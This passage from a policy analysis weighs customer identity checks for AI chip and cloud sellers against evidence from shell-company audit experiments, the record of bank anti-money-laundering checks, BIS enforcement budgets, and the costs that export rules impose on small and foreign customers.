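Of 7,146 approaches, 4,365 got no reply and 747 got a refusal. Agents asked for photo identification in 1,418 replies. In the remaining 616, or 22 percent of all replies, they offered a company without asking for any. On average, a customer had to make 11 or 12 approaches to get such an offer.

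Agents in tax havens followed the rules much more often than those in rich countries. To find one that didn't, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in the havens, about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD. In the United States most agents never replied, but 274 of the 660 replies (42 percent) included no request for identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related study of 1,639 firms by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries followed the rules less often than those elsewhere.

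The agents also paid very little attention to risk. Sharman (2014) notes two exceptions in *Global Shell Games*, a summary for an anti-corruption blog. Agents were wary of customers who looked like terrorist financiers, and American agents became more careful when the email falsely claimed that the tax authorities enforced the rules.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. By then many governments had tightened their laws, and some had opened public registers of company owners. The share of approaches that produced an offer without any identification rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 percent, while the share that led to a request for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The second pool of agents was different, so the change may mean little, but there is no sign of improvement. Nobody checked the entries in the registers (the British one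 listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven), which may be why they didn't help much.

The experiment may overstate the problem because the researchers counted what agents wrote in emails, and some agents might have asked for a passport before taking the money. It may also understate the problem because the researchers counted silence as a success for the rules, when many agents probably ignored the email because they never deal with foreigners.

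A barred buyer needs only one careless seller. If each seller has a 5 percent chance of accepting a barred buyer, the buyer has a 40 percent chance of being accepted by at least one of ten sellers, and is almost certain to be accepted by at least one of a hundred. The same quality of check is therefore worth much more among a few server makers than among hundreds of resellers, unless sellers warn each other about the buyers they turn down.

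The method would also be fairly easy to copy. BIS, or an industry body with its permission, could pose as a new Singapore company with no website and ask each of a few hundred resellers and data centres for 50 servers. Within weeks it would know how many asked who owned the company, which is the figure missing from every calculation above. Sellers who knew that any order might be a test would also have more reason to check.

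### What banks spend and what they stop

Banks have the longest record of customer checks. The best-known estimate of what these checks achieve, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that the whole system reduces criminal finances by less than 0.1 percent. Authorities seize about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties (quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution).

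In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime made a similarly low estimate, that authorities seize much less than 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably around 0.2 percent. The total is very uncertain because criminals do not report what they launder. Standard Chartered's *How to Effectively Tackle Financial Crime in 2020* (2020) cites UN estimates of between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year.

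Pol himself warned that the data are poorly validated. The cost figure is also hard to interpret, because a bank would do some of this work anyway to avoid fraud and bad loans. The biggest weakness is that money seized measures only part of the benefit. A check also works if it deters a criminal, makes laundering more expensive or leaves records that help a later investigation. Similarly, the number of servers customs officers seize is a poor measure of how many buyers gave up. Chips at least have a black-market price, which reflects how hard they are to get.

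Judge and Kashyap (2024) conclude in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the system is complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective, though they accept that effectiveness is hard to measure. In 2019 David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, said that its reviews of banks' preventive measures showed "a 100% failure rate", because banks ticked boxes instead of looking for risk. This fits the shell-company experiment, in which obviously risky customers got much the same answers as ordinary ones.

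Customer checks may still be worth their cost for AI sellers. Criminal money can move through any of thousands of banks and leaves no physical trace, whereas a few sellers fill the largest chip orders, and the chips need a building with a lot of power. But a rule that made every small cloud company collect passports from every customer would have most of the features that made bank checks expensive and few of those that might make AI checks effective.

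### How many people BIS can send

Sellers' incentives depend on the chance of detection, which depends largely on BIS. Its enforcement unit had 299 posts and $122 million in fiscal year 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the agency head's July testimony to Congress. Only 25 of its officials worked overseas. Even if each visited two sites a week for 48 weeks, they would make 2,400 visits a year to check on every kind of controlled product worldwide, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

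Kessler told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. A rule that made sellers report every flag would overwhelm them with false alarms. The single cloud provider in the example above would send 538 reports, 498 of them about honest customers. If it reported only after its fuller check, it would send 61, most of them worth reading.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration wants $301 million and 669 enforcement posts, 65 of them overseas. The $179 million increase is about 7 percent of what the Southeast Asian firm in the Super Micro case spent on servers in two years. The larger staff would probably be worth the money if it stopped even one scheme of that size.

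Congress has not yet approved the $450 million requested for the whole agency, which is almost twice the $235 million it received for 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but the bill was still a committee draft in mid-November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). A House bill for 2026 would have given BIS $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but the agency received $68 million less. Its earlier growth was slow, from 403 funded posts across the whole agency in 2013 to 585 in 2024, by GAO's count.

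Fines have grown much faster. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Kessler said that too many companies had previously seen export controls as "a cost of doing business", as a seller would if it did the deterrence calculation and found the fine too small. But a few large cases determine each year's total. The Applied Materials settlement alone equalled more than three quarters of the 2025 figure, so we can infer little from the increase about how likely BIS is to catch an ordinary smuggler.

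Almost all of the requested increase would go to enforcement instead of licensing, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*. Adding a few people to answer exporters' questions would be a cheap way to prevent mistakes like Bosch's.

### Who else pays

The customers a check harms most are often honest ones who are too small for the seller to find worth investigating. In the cloud example, the fuller check costs about $1.08 million and saves 473 honest customers from refusal, at about $2,300 each. A provider that makes less than that from an average customer would do better financially by refusing everyone the cheap check flags. Customers in poor countries are more likely to be small, and probably more likely to be flagged because few public records exist to confirm who they are.

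Banks have dropped customers whose business was too risky for what it earned. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. Barclays had not shown that Dahabshiil laundered money, and the firm won a court order that delayed the closure. A regulator could make AI providers less likely to drop small customers by setting a threshold that exempts them from checks, or by paying for a shared service that verifies them cheaply.

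Checking also hurts small sellers more than large ones, because much of its cost is fixed. A compliance team that costs $1 million a year takes 10 percent of revenue at a cloud company with $10 million in annual revenue, and 0.01 percent at one with $10 billion. Looney argued in a 2012 thesis on the bank rules that compliance requirements strengthen existing firms and keep smaller ones out. Looney also noted that most developing countries had no say in the bank standards but risked isolation if they ignored them. The minerals rule did the most damage to Congolese miners, who had no say in it and lost their buyers.

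The November rule's licence requirement for chips going to five countries raises a similar problem of fairness. An honest bank in Jakarta must now wait while its supplier applies for a licence to ship advanced chips, but a similar bank in Manila generally does not. BIS did not publish its evidence for each country, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), so the bank cannot easily tell what its government would have to change for Indonesia to come off the list.

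When a rule restricts trade, some of it moves elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that, in the week after the November rule on renting, sellers offered thousands of B300 chips that had been meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Asian data centres also began to look for American customers, and rental prices dipped. That is a good result if the chips go to permitted users. But their owners need to sell quickly, and the best price is in Shenzhen, where one dealer said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. For the next few months, sellers should check buyers of second-hand servers at least as carefully as buyers of new ones.

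Buyers can also move to Chinese suppliers. By April 2026, as smuggled Nvidia servers became scarce, some of China's largest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. These orders give Huawei money to improve its next chip, although it makes too few chips to replace everything Nvidia would have sold. Chinese companies might have bought Huawei's chips anyway, because their government has encouraged them to for years, so checks probably explain only part of the shift.

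Switching is easiest for users of models. Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, handled 32 percent of the world's AI text processing in March 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by Reuters. Reuters also reported in the same story that the share had nearly tripled, which would put the starting figure at about 11 percent. Better coding models drove most of the growth. But a developer in Lagos whose passport fails an American company's verification can start using a Chinese model the same afternoon, so for ordinary uses a strict identity check may lose the customer without preventing anything.

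Buyers cannot always move to a seller who does not ask for identification, though. Findley and colleagues point out that nearly every country adopted laws against money laundering under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force, although many people in the 1990s had expected countries to compete for criminal money by weakening their rules. Agents in the tax havens, which came under the most pressure, ended up asking for identification more often than agents in the countries that had applied the pressure. The United States could put similar pressure on the few places with large data centres, provided that it held its own resellers and cloud companies to the same standard.
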